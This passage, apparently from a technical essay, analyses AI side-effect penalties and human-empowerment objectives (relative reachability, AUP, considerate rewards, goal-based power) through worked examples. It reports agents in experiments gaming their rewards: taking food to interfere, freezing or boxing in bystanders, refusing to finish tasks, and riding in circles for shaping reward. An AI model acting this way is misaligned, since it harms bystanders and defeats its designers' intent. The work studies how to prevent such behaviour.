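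A different f would, such as one that counts losses in full and subtracts a quarter of the gains. The penalty is then 0 for doing nothing, 0.094 for Swap, 0.125 for Loss and −0.125 for Expansion. The robot would have to assume that existing options matter four times as much as new ones, but it would not need to know anything about this particular person. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. tested only the two functions that RR and AUP use, so there is no experimental evidence about one like this.

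Giving credit for gains is also risky, because an agent in the Sushi world can then benefit from interfering. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same objection to maximising empowerment, and they could not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that would avoid the problem. Giving no credit for gains is a crude way to remove that incentive, but it works in their tests if the baseline is well chosen.

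### Weights, and the knowledge they require

The other way to distinguish D from E is to give some options more weight than others. All three approaches leave room for this. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an expected value, so that each goal counts in proportion to its probability p_g of being the person's goal:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g p_g · C(s, g)^ζ

With eight equally likely goals, this lowers every score by 3 bits and leaves the ranking unchanged. With the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the ranking becomes the sensible one. For comparison, the table also uses these probabilities as weights for the two penalties.

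| Agent's action | Goal-based power, weighted | RR penalty, weighted | AUP-style penalty, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | −0.62 bits | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Loss | −0.74 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expansion | 0 bits | 0 | 0.20 |

Even with weights, the RR penalty still doesn't distinguish Swap from Loss, and the AUP-style penalty is still as high for Expansion as for Loss. Substitution also remains possible. A robot that removes D and supplies E, F, G and H leaves weighted power at exactly −0.32 bits, because four goals at 0.05 make up for one at 0.2. If some options should never be traded for others, such as being able to leave one's own house, a weighted total can't guarantee that, though with a large enough weight only a very large gain in other options could offset the loss.

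Deciding where the weights come from is harder. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that starts out ignorant of a person's goals and updates its beliefs about them as it observes the person. A designer could place the robot anywhere between a pure empowerer and a pure assistant by adjusting how fast it learns and unlearns.

This means the robot must again guess what the person actually wants. If it becomes certain that the person wants A, the capabilities for B, C and D no longer count, and it can destroy all three without lowering its score. Unlearning would presumably prevent that certainty. Giving up neutrality also weakens the case for the formula, because the remaining axioms do not determine the weights.

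If the weights were fixed and based on people in general, the robot would need to know something about human values but nothing about the individual. The weights might come from language models, as Heitzig and Potham hope the list of goals will. The robot would serve people with unusual needs worst. Few people use a wheelchair ramp, for example, so it would get a low weight, and the robot might give it up to keep a more popular option.

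Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the state weights from human feedback, which would explicitly bring knowledge of human values into RR. These weights would reflect how much it matters that a state *can* be reached, which isn't quite the same as how much people want to reach it. Most people want a fire escape to stay usable, even though hardly anybody wants to climb down one. With equal weights, RR also protects access to states that nobody should want. A robot that locks away the bleach makes it harder to reach the states in which a child has drunk it, and RR penalises the robot for that unless those states have a weight of 0.

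Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a built-in penalty could reduce the amount of human input an agent needs, though they don't expect it to make that input unnecessary. They doubt that an agent could easily learn a general rule against side effects from human oversight alone. On that view, equal weights are a starting point, and people correct them where they turn out to be badly wrong. This modest claim is probably right, but nobody could weight every state individually in any but a very small world. The agent would have to generalise from a few judgements to many states, and might do so badly.

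Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary rewards that are somewhat relevant to the agent's surroundings. A factory might train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with the equipment. It would keep the Q-functions from this training and use them as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. The agent would then be penalised for altering vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment, in proportion to how much each action affected its ability to do the earlier jobs. They present this as speculation and did not test it.

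Of the three suggestions, this one requires the least knowledge of human values. The designer has to know which jobs matter in the factory, but not how much each outcome is worth or what might go wrong. A single objective about vases covers every way of losing the ability to handle them, whether the agent drops them, crushes them or locks them away. However, this approach protects only what the listed jobs depend on. None of the three jobs depends on the personal papers somebody keeps in a drawer, for example, so the agent could throw them out without penalty.

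This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) quotes a criticism of AUP by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks it is hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do something useful. The eight outcomes illustrate this on a small scale. Neither empowerment nor the AUP-style penalty makes assumptions about values. Empowerment rewards Expansion but doesn't protect D, while the penalty protects D but discourages Expansion more than anything else available.

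Turner has since moved away from using the auxiliary set to represent everything people might want. In a comment on Barnett's overview, he calls it "a mistake" to have introduced AUP with all possible utility functions, and says AUP is meant to stop an agent from gaining or losing power. He thinks the agent's own task could serve as the only auxiliary reward for that purpose. This requires no knowledge of human values, but it no longer protects particular options. If the task is to bring about A, the penalty in the eight-outcome example is zero for Swap, Loss and Expansion, because A remains reachable in all three.

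## Whose options are protected

In the eight-outcome example, every measure used the person's options, so only the formulas differed. RR, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, and AUP both use the agent's options. In both formulas, people are only part of the environment, as a conveyor belt would be, so any protection these penalties give to people's options is indirect.

### The agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's

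Indirect protection may work partly because people and agents share a world. When a robot breaks a vase, neither the robot nor a person can put flowers in it. Turner and colleagues extend the point to goals that seem unrelated, since somebody who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. But their evidence for such overlap, the success of five random rewards in the Options world, concerns a single agent. It suggests that an agent's ability to reach one goal correlates with its ability to reach others. The experiments didn't measure whether the agent's ability to reach a goal also correlates with a person's ability to reach it.

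The AUP agents avoided the person in the Damage world because contact removes the person from the grid, which changes what the agent can bring about afterwards. They would have avoided a vase for the same reason.

The other reason is that designers act through the agent. When they correct its reward, as in Turner and colleagues' repeated game, what they can still achieve depends on what the agent can still do. If somebody wants a clean floor and doesn't mind who cleans it, the robot's ability to clean floors is itself the option worth protecting, so no proxy is needed.

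This argument is better than the first but covers less. It applies only to people who can give the agent tasks, and only while the agent is working and does as they ask. It leaves out neighbours and visitors, and things people want to do for themselves, such as getting into their own house.

### A keypad and a crawl space

Suppose a resident opens the front door with a key. A robot whose job is to make the house more secure replaces the lock with a keypad and sets a code that only it knows. The resident can be inside or outside, and the door can have the old lock or the keypad, so there are four states. With either lock, the robot can let the resident in or out in one step. It has kept the old lock, so it can also change the locks back in one step. The resident starts outside.

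With γ = 1, the robot can reach all four states both before and after the change, so the RR penalty is 0. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.005, because two of the states are now one step further away.

The same formula can be applied to the resident's actions, with the robot idle. Before the change, the resident could be outside or inside, with the old lock on the door. After it, they can only be outside, with a keypad on the door. They have lost two of the four states, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5, and their empowerment has fallen from 1 bit to 0.

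AUP does no better. The bound given earlier implies that a change the agent can undo in one step moves each attainable utility by at most 1, whatever the auxiliary rewards are. That is small, since attainable utility can reach 250 at Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996. A more capable agent can easily undo more changes, so it could lock people out of more places with little penalty.

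Adding an auxiliary reward for the resident being inside the house doesn't help, even though that is the right goal. The robot can earn this reward by opening the door, so its attainable utility hardly changes.

Telling the resident the code would fix the problem, but RR can penalise the robot for doing so. If each state also records whether the resident knows the code, there are eight states. The robot can reach all eight before it tells the resident but only four afterwards, assuming that it can't change the code or make anyone forget it. The penalty for sharing the code is therefore 0.5, whereas there was no penalty for fitting the keypad.

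The argument that people act through the agent is a partial defence here. If the robot opens the door whenever the resident asks, the resident loses some independence but can still come and go, and an empowerment calculation that includes the robot's cooperation still gives 1 bit. The defence fails if the robot's battery runs flat, or if the person at the door is a lodger the robot doesn't take orders from. It also fails for the person in the vat whom Tong and colleagues' penalised agent almost never freed.

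The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. Suppose the house has a crawl space that only the robot fits into, and nobody keeps anything there. The robot's quickest way to stop a draught is to seal the hatch permanently. The robot can stand in ten places, five of them in the crawl space, and the hatch can be open or sealed, so there are 20 states. Before sealing the hatch, the robot can reach all 20, since it can seal the hatch from either side. After sealing it from outside, the robot can reach only five.

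The RR penalty is 15/20, or 0.75, even though no person has lost anything. AUP gives a similar result when each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The highest of 20 such rewards averages 0.95 and the highest of five averages 0.83, so if we ignore travelling time, the robot's attainable utility falls by about 30 out of 250.

Changing the penalty weight β can't correct both mistakes. A higher weight further discourages the robot from sealing the hatch but barely discourages it from fitting the keypad, because the penalty for the keypad is already close to 0.

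The agent's abilities are a reasonable proxy for people's when the danger is that something will break, but a poor one when the danger is that control will pass from a person to the agent, as with locks, passwords and bookings. A software agent that removes somebody's access to a shared folder can usually restore it, so either penalty for the change is almost zero.

### Rewards for future tasks and for other people's prospects

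In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to do later tasks:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

Here i runs over possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of task i. V_i(s) is the reachability of that state from s, which is again the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't, because the formula treats 1 − γ as the chance that the agent has to switch to a new task at each step.

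This is the version that gave an agent a reason to take a person's food away. To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. Both agents then set out for the same goal, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it:

V_i(s, s′) = the expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

where N′ is the number of steps that the imaginary agent needs from its own state s′. If the goal would have become unreachable anyway, the imaginary agent never arrives, and the real agent gains nothing by keeping the goal within reach. When chance plays no part, V_i(s, s′) is simply the smaller of the two agents' reachabilities. The reward then creates the same incentives as RR with the inaction baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it gives the agent no reason to interfere.

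They tested the reward in 2020 on small grid worlds, including the Sushi and Box worlds. When they calculated the reward exactly and included the imaginary agent, their agent caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the sushi. Without the imaginary agent, it took the sushi in every episode. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, which had three coins to collect and three boxes that the agent could push into places from which it couldn't retrieve them. In that world, a neural-network approximation left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

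To use this method, a designer needs a distribution over tasks, a default policy and a way to predict how the world changes, including what people do in it. Nobody has to know what any person wants. But every V_i still measures the agent's own ability, so the keypad incurs as small a penalty as it does under RR.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects in place of the agent's. In their basic set-up, the agent finishes its job and then others act in the world it has left behind. At its last step, the agent receives

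α₁ · r(s, a) + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

and at every earlier step it receives only the first term. Each V is a value function that somebody might have, which gives the reward they can expect from the final state s′, and P(V) is its probability. The two numbers α₁ and α₂ are *caring coefficients*. If α₂ is 0, the agent considers only its own reward, and if α₁ is 0, it considers only other people's.

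Suppose that, by the robot's estimates, the resident is equally likely to want to come in or go for a walk, and either would be worth 10 to them. With the old lock, the sum is 10. With the keypad, the walk is still worth 10 but coming in is worth 0, so the sum is 5. If γ, α₁ and α₂ are all 1, fitting the keypad reduces the robot's reward by 5.

Alamdari and colleagues also give a worst-case version, which uses only the value function with the lowest value. In this example, the lowest value falls from 10 to 0, so the keypad reduces the robot's reward by 10. A third version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot then loses reward for making somebody worse off than they were at the start but gains none for making them better off. This is RR's rule of counting only losses, applied to people. But the robot can still harm somebody and then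 do them just enough good to cancel the harm, and the starting-state baseline can give it a reason to interfere.

In a small example, several agents want to play with a doll and enter the world at different points. An agent using the basic formula leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case formula, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the losses-only formula, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put one agent at a disadvantage.

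The main experiments used a grid world in which two agents each make a box. They need wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. As in the keypad problem, an agent that leaves with the key stops the other from finishing. In one experiment, both agents were in the world at once, and the first received a share of the second's reward at every step.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
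|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

In the first row, the first agent walks off with the key. Returning it would leave that agent 1 worse off and the second agent 90 better off, so returning it is worthwhile for any α₂ above 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first agent 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, leaving the total unchanged. A very small amount of consideration therefore achieved all the improvement in the total, although the threshold depends on how much the second agent loses in this particular world.

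In another example, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. If the first agent gives the owner a coefficient of 1, it goes around the garden. If it gives the owner a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence, even though it loses 50 by doing so, because stopping the third agent from crossing now counts as a gain of 200. The third agent then has to take the longer path too, so giving one person more consideration can restrict another.

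The method depends on knowing what other people might want and how well they could get it. The agent doesn't need to know how many people there are or what actions they can take, because the value functions already reflect the effects of both. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how an agent would acquire a realistic set of value functions, beyond suggesting observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They also note that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that it is hard to choose coefficients that correct for this.

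Adding everything at the end creates a further problem, because an agent that expects a large deduction for its effect on others can avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, the agent can always finish, and there is no discounting.

| Measure | Whose abilities or prospects | What the agent must know about other people |
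|---|---|---|
| RR and AUP | The agent's | How their behaviour changes its surroundings |
| Future-task reward (Krakovna and colleagues) | The agent's | The same |
| Considerate reward (Alamdari and colleagues) | Other people's | What they might want and how well they would do |
| Human empowerment | Other people's | What actions they can take and what they can perceive |
| Goal-based power (Heitzig and Potham) | Other people's | How they would act for each possible goal |

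The bottom three measures would register the resident's loss of access, but they need a model of the resident. If that model is wrong, the agent can protect options that the resident doesn't have. RR and AUP avoid this risk because they don't model the resident.

### When helping one person harms another

An agent that measures one person's options may still ignore everybody else's. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. They call the person whom the assistant serves the *user* and anyone else it affects a *bystander*. The disempowerment of a bystander is

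D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with discounting. If D is above 0, the trained assistant has left the bystander with less influence than the reference assistant would have. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this happens. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and harm the bystander three more times per episode than the reference assistant does, after discounting. If each such action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.1 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on how often an assistant chooses such actions, and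 not only on whether the surroundings permit them.

Yang and colleagues ran their tests in Disempower-Grid, a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, receive a reward of 1, and then get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant can move boxes out of the way. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment over three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. They used 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted the layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

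| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would disempower them in about half of the layouts. Most of the figures are unremarkable by that standard, but the 96% is striking. The 27% and 31% suggest that an assistant maximising the user's empowerment often did the bystander no harm. The two objectives differed significantly only in the bottom two rows, so the choice of objective mattered more when the assistant could do more.

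Yang and colleagues suggest why the ability to freeze people had such different effects. An assistant that works from the user's inferred goal may treat the bystander's movements as disruptive noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that estimates the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to stop them. The experiments don't test this hypothesis separately.

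In sample episodes from the layouts with the most disempowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull them built a narrow gap and stood in it. Another found the bystander boxed into a corner and left them there, because the user's goal never appeared in that square. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

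The formulas imply that a penalty based on the assistant's own abilities would have prevented few of these cases, though Yang and colleagues didn't test one. An assistant can step off a goal or out of a gap at any time, and a frozen person can move again after three steps, so standing in the way or freezing someone barely changes what the assistant can still achieve. Leaving somebody in a corner is inaction, which carries no penalty with the stepwise baseline. The penalty would have been large only when the assistant pushed boxes where it couldn't retrieve them.

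The percentages shouldn't be carried over to other settings, because the program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start, which always gave a reason to move things. The estimate of empowerment is also rough. It varies a person's first move and then simulates two more steps in which everyone moves at random, so it reflects where the assistant has put things but not how the assistant would respond to the person.

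As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

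Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much the assistant owes its user, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct way to set the weights. They add that the method requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A scheduling assistant might know this for one team, but probably not for everyone who uses the building.

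### Adding up power across people

A plain sum also permits severe trades. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and an assistant can raise the user to 4 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The sum rises from 2 to 4, so an assistant that maximises it will do so. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that rejects this trade:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where h runs over people, I_h is each person's goal-based power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, each additional bit halves a person's term in the sum. The sum therefore measures how disempowered people are, and the minus sign turns it back into a measure of power. For the user and the bystander, the proposed trade changes P from 0 to −0.09.

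As with individual power, the formula comes from axioms. P must rise when anybody gains power, and it must not depend on which person has which amount. Transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, as long as this doesn't reverse their order. Adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham chose this last condition because they want to prevent disempowerment and give little weight to gains by people who are already very powerful.

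The most striking consequence concerns a person's last bit, which is the choice between two things. Let ξ be 1, and suppose two people have 1 bit each:

2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹ = 1, so P = −log₂ 1 = 0

If the robot takes the first person's choice away, their power is 0 bits and their term becomes 2⁰, or 1. Let x be the second person's new power:

P = −log₂ (1 + 2^(−x))

However large x is, 2^(−x) is greater than 0, so the sum is greater than 1 and P is below 0. With x = 5, P is −0.04, and with x = 20 it is about −0.000001. As x grows, P approaches its old value but never reaches it, so no gain for the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

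The protection weakens as soon as there are more people. With three people who have 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 2 bits, the sum is 1 + ¼ + ¼, which is 1.5 again. Anything above 2 bits each counts as an improvement. In general, one person's last bit is safe from trades with k others who have 1 bit each if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1 this covers one other person, and at ξ = 2 it covers three. Protecting everybody in a city of a million would require a ξ of about 20. But then a small gain for one person would count about a million times as much as the same gain for somebody with one more bit of power, so the robot would ignore almost everyone except the least powerful person. This is close to another of Alamdari and colleagues' formulas, which uses only the prospects of the worst-off person.

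This formula protects a person's last bit of power no more than any other bit. If two people are equally powerful, no gain for one can make up for the other losing a whole bit, whatever level they start from. Dropping from 1,000 equally reliable options to 500 is therefore treated the same as dropping from two to one. Heitzig and Potham accept that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everybody has some minimal individual rights. That is a good reason to protect a person's last choice, but a much weaker reason to protect 500 of someone's 1,000 options.

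The protection disappears if the other person starts out worse off. Suppose one person has 1 bit and the other has none. Swapping their positions leaves P unchanged, and P rises if the second person ends up with more than 1 bit, so the robot can take away one person's last choice to benefit someone who had none.

The formula usually favours sharing resources equally. If each unit of a resource gives a person 1 bit, P is 1 when two people have two units each and −0.09 when one person has all four. Heitzig and Potham note that the preference can reverse when power grows sharply with resources. For example, suppose two people each need a ramp to have any choice about leaving home, and there is only enough wood for one. Building half a ramp for each leaves both with 0 bits and P at −1, while building a whole ramp for one gives −0.58. A robot with this objective would build the whole ramp, which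 seems right.

Heitzig and Potham largely avoid the problem of scale that Alamdari and colleagues describe. A person's capability for a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. A longer list of possible goals could still raise a person's score, so the designer has to draw up everyone's list in a comparable way.

The rule that P must not depend on who has the power is a practical problem for personal assistants with this objective, because the buyer gets no priority over strangers whom the assistant could also affect. A designer can use the caring coefficients to favour the user, but then has to decide by how much.

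The score P also depends on who is counted. Two people with 1 bit of power each give P = 0, and one person with 1 bit gives P = 1, so the score would rise if somebody dropped out of the calculation. If one of the two dies and the robot still counts them, with a power of 0 bits, P falls to −0.58 instead. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise when a robot's decisions affect very large numbers of people.

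Despite these difficulties, P reflects who loses power, which no penalty on the agent's own abilities can do. Suppose person A has 3 bits of power and person B has 1. A robot can fit its keypad to a shed that nobody uses, a door that A needs, or a door that B needs. Losing access to a door reduces its user's power by 1 bit. The robot can open all the doors equally easily and can change any lock back.

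| Where the robot fits the keypad | RR penalty on the robot's abilities (γ = 1) | Sum of both people's power | P (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unused shed | 0 | 4 bits | 0.68 |
| A's door | 0 | 3 bits | 0.42 |
| B's door | 0 | 3 bits | −0.17 |

The zeros don't depend on the details of RR. In the general formula for these penalties, each V_x is the best that the agent itself could do. If two actions leave the agent equally able to reach every state and earn every reward, every V_x is the same for both, and so is the penalty, whatever weights, auxiliary rewards or baseline the designer chooses. The penalty is therefore the same for A's door, B's door and a door that nobody uses.

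## Combining each measure with a task reward

An agent with a task has to weigh its task reward against people's options or its own. RR and AUP subtract a penalty from the task reward. A measure of human power, E, can be added to the task reward as a bonus of w per bit, or used as a constraint, so that the agent maximises task reward without letting E fall below a floor. A designer can also leave out the task reward and have the agent pursue E alone.

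With a penalty or bonus, the agent trades options off against task reward, so a large enough reward can justify any loss of options. A constraint sets a minimum level of options that the agent may not go below for any reward, but it gives no value to options above that minimum.

### AUP's weight and scaling term

The full AUP reward, as Turner and colleagues define it, is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

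where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The scaling term is usually the agent's total attainable utility if it idles for a step:

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op)

For the robot standing in front of the vase, the two auxiliary Q-values after idling were 7.29 and 8.1, which add up to a scale of 15.39. Dividing the penalty of 8.19 for going through the vase by this scale gives 0.53. If the designer had set both auxiliary rewards at 1,000 instead of 10, the penalty and the scale would each be a hundred times larger, and the result would still be 0.53.

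Some arbitrary choices still affect the scaled penalty. Suppose episodes never end and the designer adds 1 to an auxiliary reward at every step. With γ at 0.996, this adds 250 to each Q-value for that reward without changing the best policy or the differences between Q-values. If the original rewards were at most 1, the scale at least doubles and the scaled penalty falls by half or more. Turner and colleagues prove that dividing by the penalty for some mild action avoids this problem.

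They also show that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the behaviour the same. Their default of 0.67 therefore means little without their task reward of 1. They loosely interpret λ as the designer's view of how badly the task reward might be misspecified.

In the grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes a task that requires reaching a goal square. The episode ends at that square and the agent can't get any auxiliary reward afterwards, so every auxiliary Q-value for the last step is 0. The penalty for that step is therefore the sum of the Q-values for idling. The scale is the same sum, so dividing the penalty by it gives 1, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. This reward is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 but negative when λ is above 1, so the agent then does better by idling, which has no penalty.

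This happens whatever the auxiliary rewards are, even if the agent has done no damage on the way, because the calculation treats the end of the episode as the loss of everything the agent could have done later. A designer could presumably avoid the limit by calculating the auxiliary Q-values as though the world continued after the task was done.

### A bonus that cancels itself out

A designer who wants a robot to support human power might reward each action for the change it makes. A natural formula is

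bonus = γE(s′) − E(s)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. Surprisingly, this bonus has no effect on what the robot should do.

The reason comes from work on *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards that help an agent learn faster, such as a small reward for getting closer to its goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward doesn't change the optimal policy, where Φ, called a *potential*, is any function of the state. Human power is a function of the state, so the bonus above has this form.

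To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any sequence of states:

(γE(s₁) − E(s₀)) + γ(γE(s₂) − E(s₁)) + γ²(γE(s₃) − E(s₂)) + … = −E(s₀)

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and the last positive term shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. The total therefore depends only on the starting state, which the robot can't change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the same proof for Q-values. The bonus lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change.

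Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot permanently reduces a person's power from 3 bits to 2. The bonus on that step is 0.99 × 2 − 3, or −1.02. If the robot had left the person alone, the bonus would have been 0.99 × 3 − 3, or −0.03, so the robot is 0.99 worse off. But on every later step it receives −0.02 instead of −0.03, and that extra 0.01 per step, discounted and added up forever, comes to 0.99, which cancels the loss.

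The cancellation depends on the factor γ. If the designer leaves it out and uses E(s′) − E(s), the robot loses 1 for taking the bit and nothing later makes up for it. The discounted total is then

(1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · E(s_{t+1}) − E(s₀)

which ranks policies in the same way as a reward for the *level* of human power at each step.

The cancellation also fails in two other cases. In the first, the episode ends after T steps, which leaves a term γ^T · E(s_T) that rewards the robot for the power people have at the end. The second involves goal-based power, which depends on the robot's later actions as well as on the state. If the designer calculated E separately for each policy the robot might follow, the total for a policy would be minus the power the person starts with under that policy. Leaving the task aside, the robot would score highest with the policy that gives the person the least power.

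Ng and colleagues wanted to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy, but a designer worried about side effects wants that policy to change, so that the robot goes round the vase. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added transition reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. According to *Reward Shaping*, their proof assumes that the environment's transitions are "complete", though a similar result holds under weaker conditions. A term of another kind can therefore protect people's options, though it may not do so in every environment.

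The designer can penalise losses without rewarding gains, compare the result with a counterfactual baseline, or reward the level of human power. The first option would fail if it were reversed to reward gains without penalising losses. Klassen cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A robot rewarded for every bit of empowerment it gives people, and not penalised for the bits it takes away, could likewise earn reward by repeatedly locking and unlocking the same door.

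Penalising only losses removes that loop. But if the comparison is with the previous step, the robot is also penalised for losses it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to interfere. Comparing with a no-op avoids this.

Suppose the reward at each step is the difference between people's current power and the power they would have had if the robot had never acted. The robot can't change this inaction baseline, so subtracting it ranks policies exactly as rewarding people's current power alone would. The baseline affects the robot's choices only when the formula treats gains and losses differently.

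A shaping bonus can still influence a robot while it is learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values already include the potential. If the potential measures human power, the bonus is equivalent to starting the robot with higher estimates for states in which people can do more. These estimates might make the robot more careful early in training, until experience replaces them.

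### What a lasting bit is worth

A reward for the level does change the optimal policy, but its weight is easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot receives w at every step for each bit of human power. A bit that lasts for ever is then worth

w + γw + γ²w + … = w / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, a lasting bit of empowerment is worth 100w, where w is the weight on empowerment. If the robot also receives a single reward of 1 for completing its task, a weight of 0.01 makes one lasting bit worth as much as the task, and a weight of 0.1 makes it worth ten times as much. If the designer then raises γ to 0.999 so that the robot plans further ahead, each lasting bit becomes ten times as valuable.

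A level reward can also give the robot a reason not to finish its task, a problem much like the one in AUP. Suppose the person has 2 bits of empowerment and the level reward stops when the task is complete. Finishing at once earns the robot 1, while idling for ever earns it 2 × 100w, or 200w. With any weight w above 0.005, the robot does better by never finishing. Here too, the calculation leaves out what people can do after the episode ends.

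The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 multiplies the value of future options by a factor that would solve both problems. The factor is 1 − γ while the task is under way and 1 when the task ends. Applying it to human power would make a lasting bit worth w for any γ. A person with a steady 2 bits would then contribute 2w in total, whether the robot finishes immediately or after a thousand steps.

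Even with the right scale, a reward for the level pays for raising power as well as for keeping it. A designer who wants only preservation can cap it at the baseline:

w · min(E, E_baseline) = w · E_baseline − w · max(E_baseline − E, 0)

If the robot can't influence the baseline, the first term on the right is a constant and the second is a penalty on lost power. A capped reward for human power is therefore equivalent to a penalty that counts only losses. The formulas for maximising and preserving power differ only in the cap, but without the cap, a robot that has finished its task still has a reason to keep rearranging people's surroundings.

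### A floor under human power

Heitzig and Potham briefly consider using human power as a constraint. The robot would optimise some other quantity, but their long-term measure of human power must either never decrease or never fall below its starting value. These rules differ once the robot has helped somebody. If it lends a person a ladder, the first rule may prevent it from ever taking the ladder back, while the second allows it to.

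They warn that such a constraint may be infeasible. Suppose the last ferry of the season leaves an island tonight. The islanders' power will fall whatever the robot does, so every action breaks the rule, including doing nothing. The robot cannot use the constraint to tell which action is least bad. The designer could instead require that people end up no worse off than if the robot had idled. Idling would then always be allowed, but this requirement would be useless wherever idling is dangerous, as it is for the car on the winding road.

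An appendix to their paper gives a more exact rule. If one of their parameters (ρ, for aversion to uncertainty) is set to 1, an action is permissible when

expected Σ_t γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP(s_t)) ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

The term 2^(−ηP) measures how disempowered people are at one moment, where P is the combined power of everyone concerned and a larger η gives more weight to moments when power is low. The sum runs over the states that follow the action, and γ_r is the robot's discount factor. The right-hand side is what the total would be if people's power stayed at its present level forever.

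If there is one person with 1 bit of power, so that P is also 1, and η is 1 and γ_r is 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.01, or 50. Permanently removing the person's only choice gives a total of 100, so the robot may not do it. If the robot removes the choice temporarily and then raises the person to 2 bits permanently, the rule permits up to 40 steps without a choice. It never permits more than 68 steps, however much power the person receives later.

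So the rule allows temporary losses that lead to something better, such as closing a staircase to put in a lift, but it forbids even small permanent losses. If the person's power falls from 1 bit to 0.99 and stays there, the total is 50.3, and the action is forbidden however valuable the task is. Whether the robot is allowed to do its job could therefore depend on an estimation error of a hundredth of a bit.

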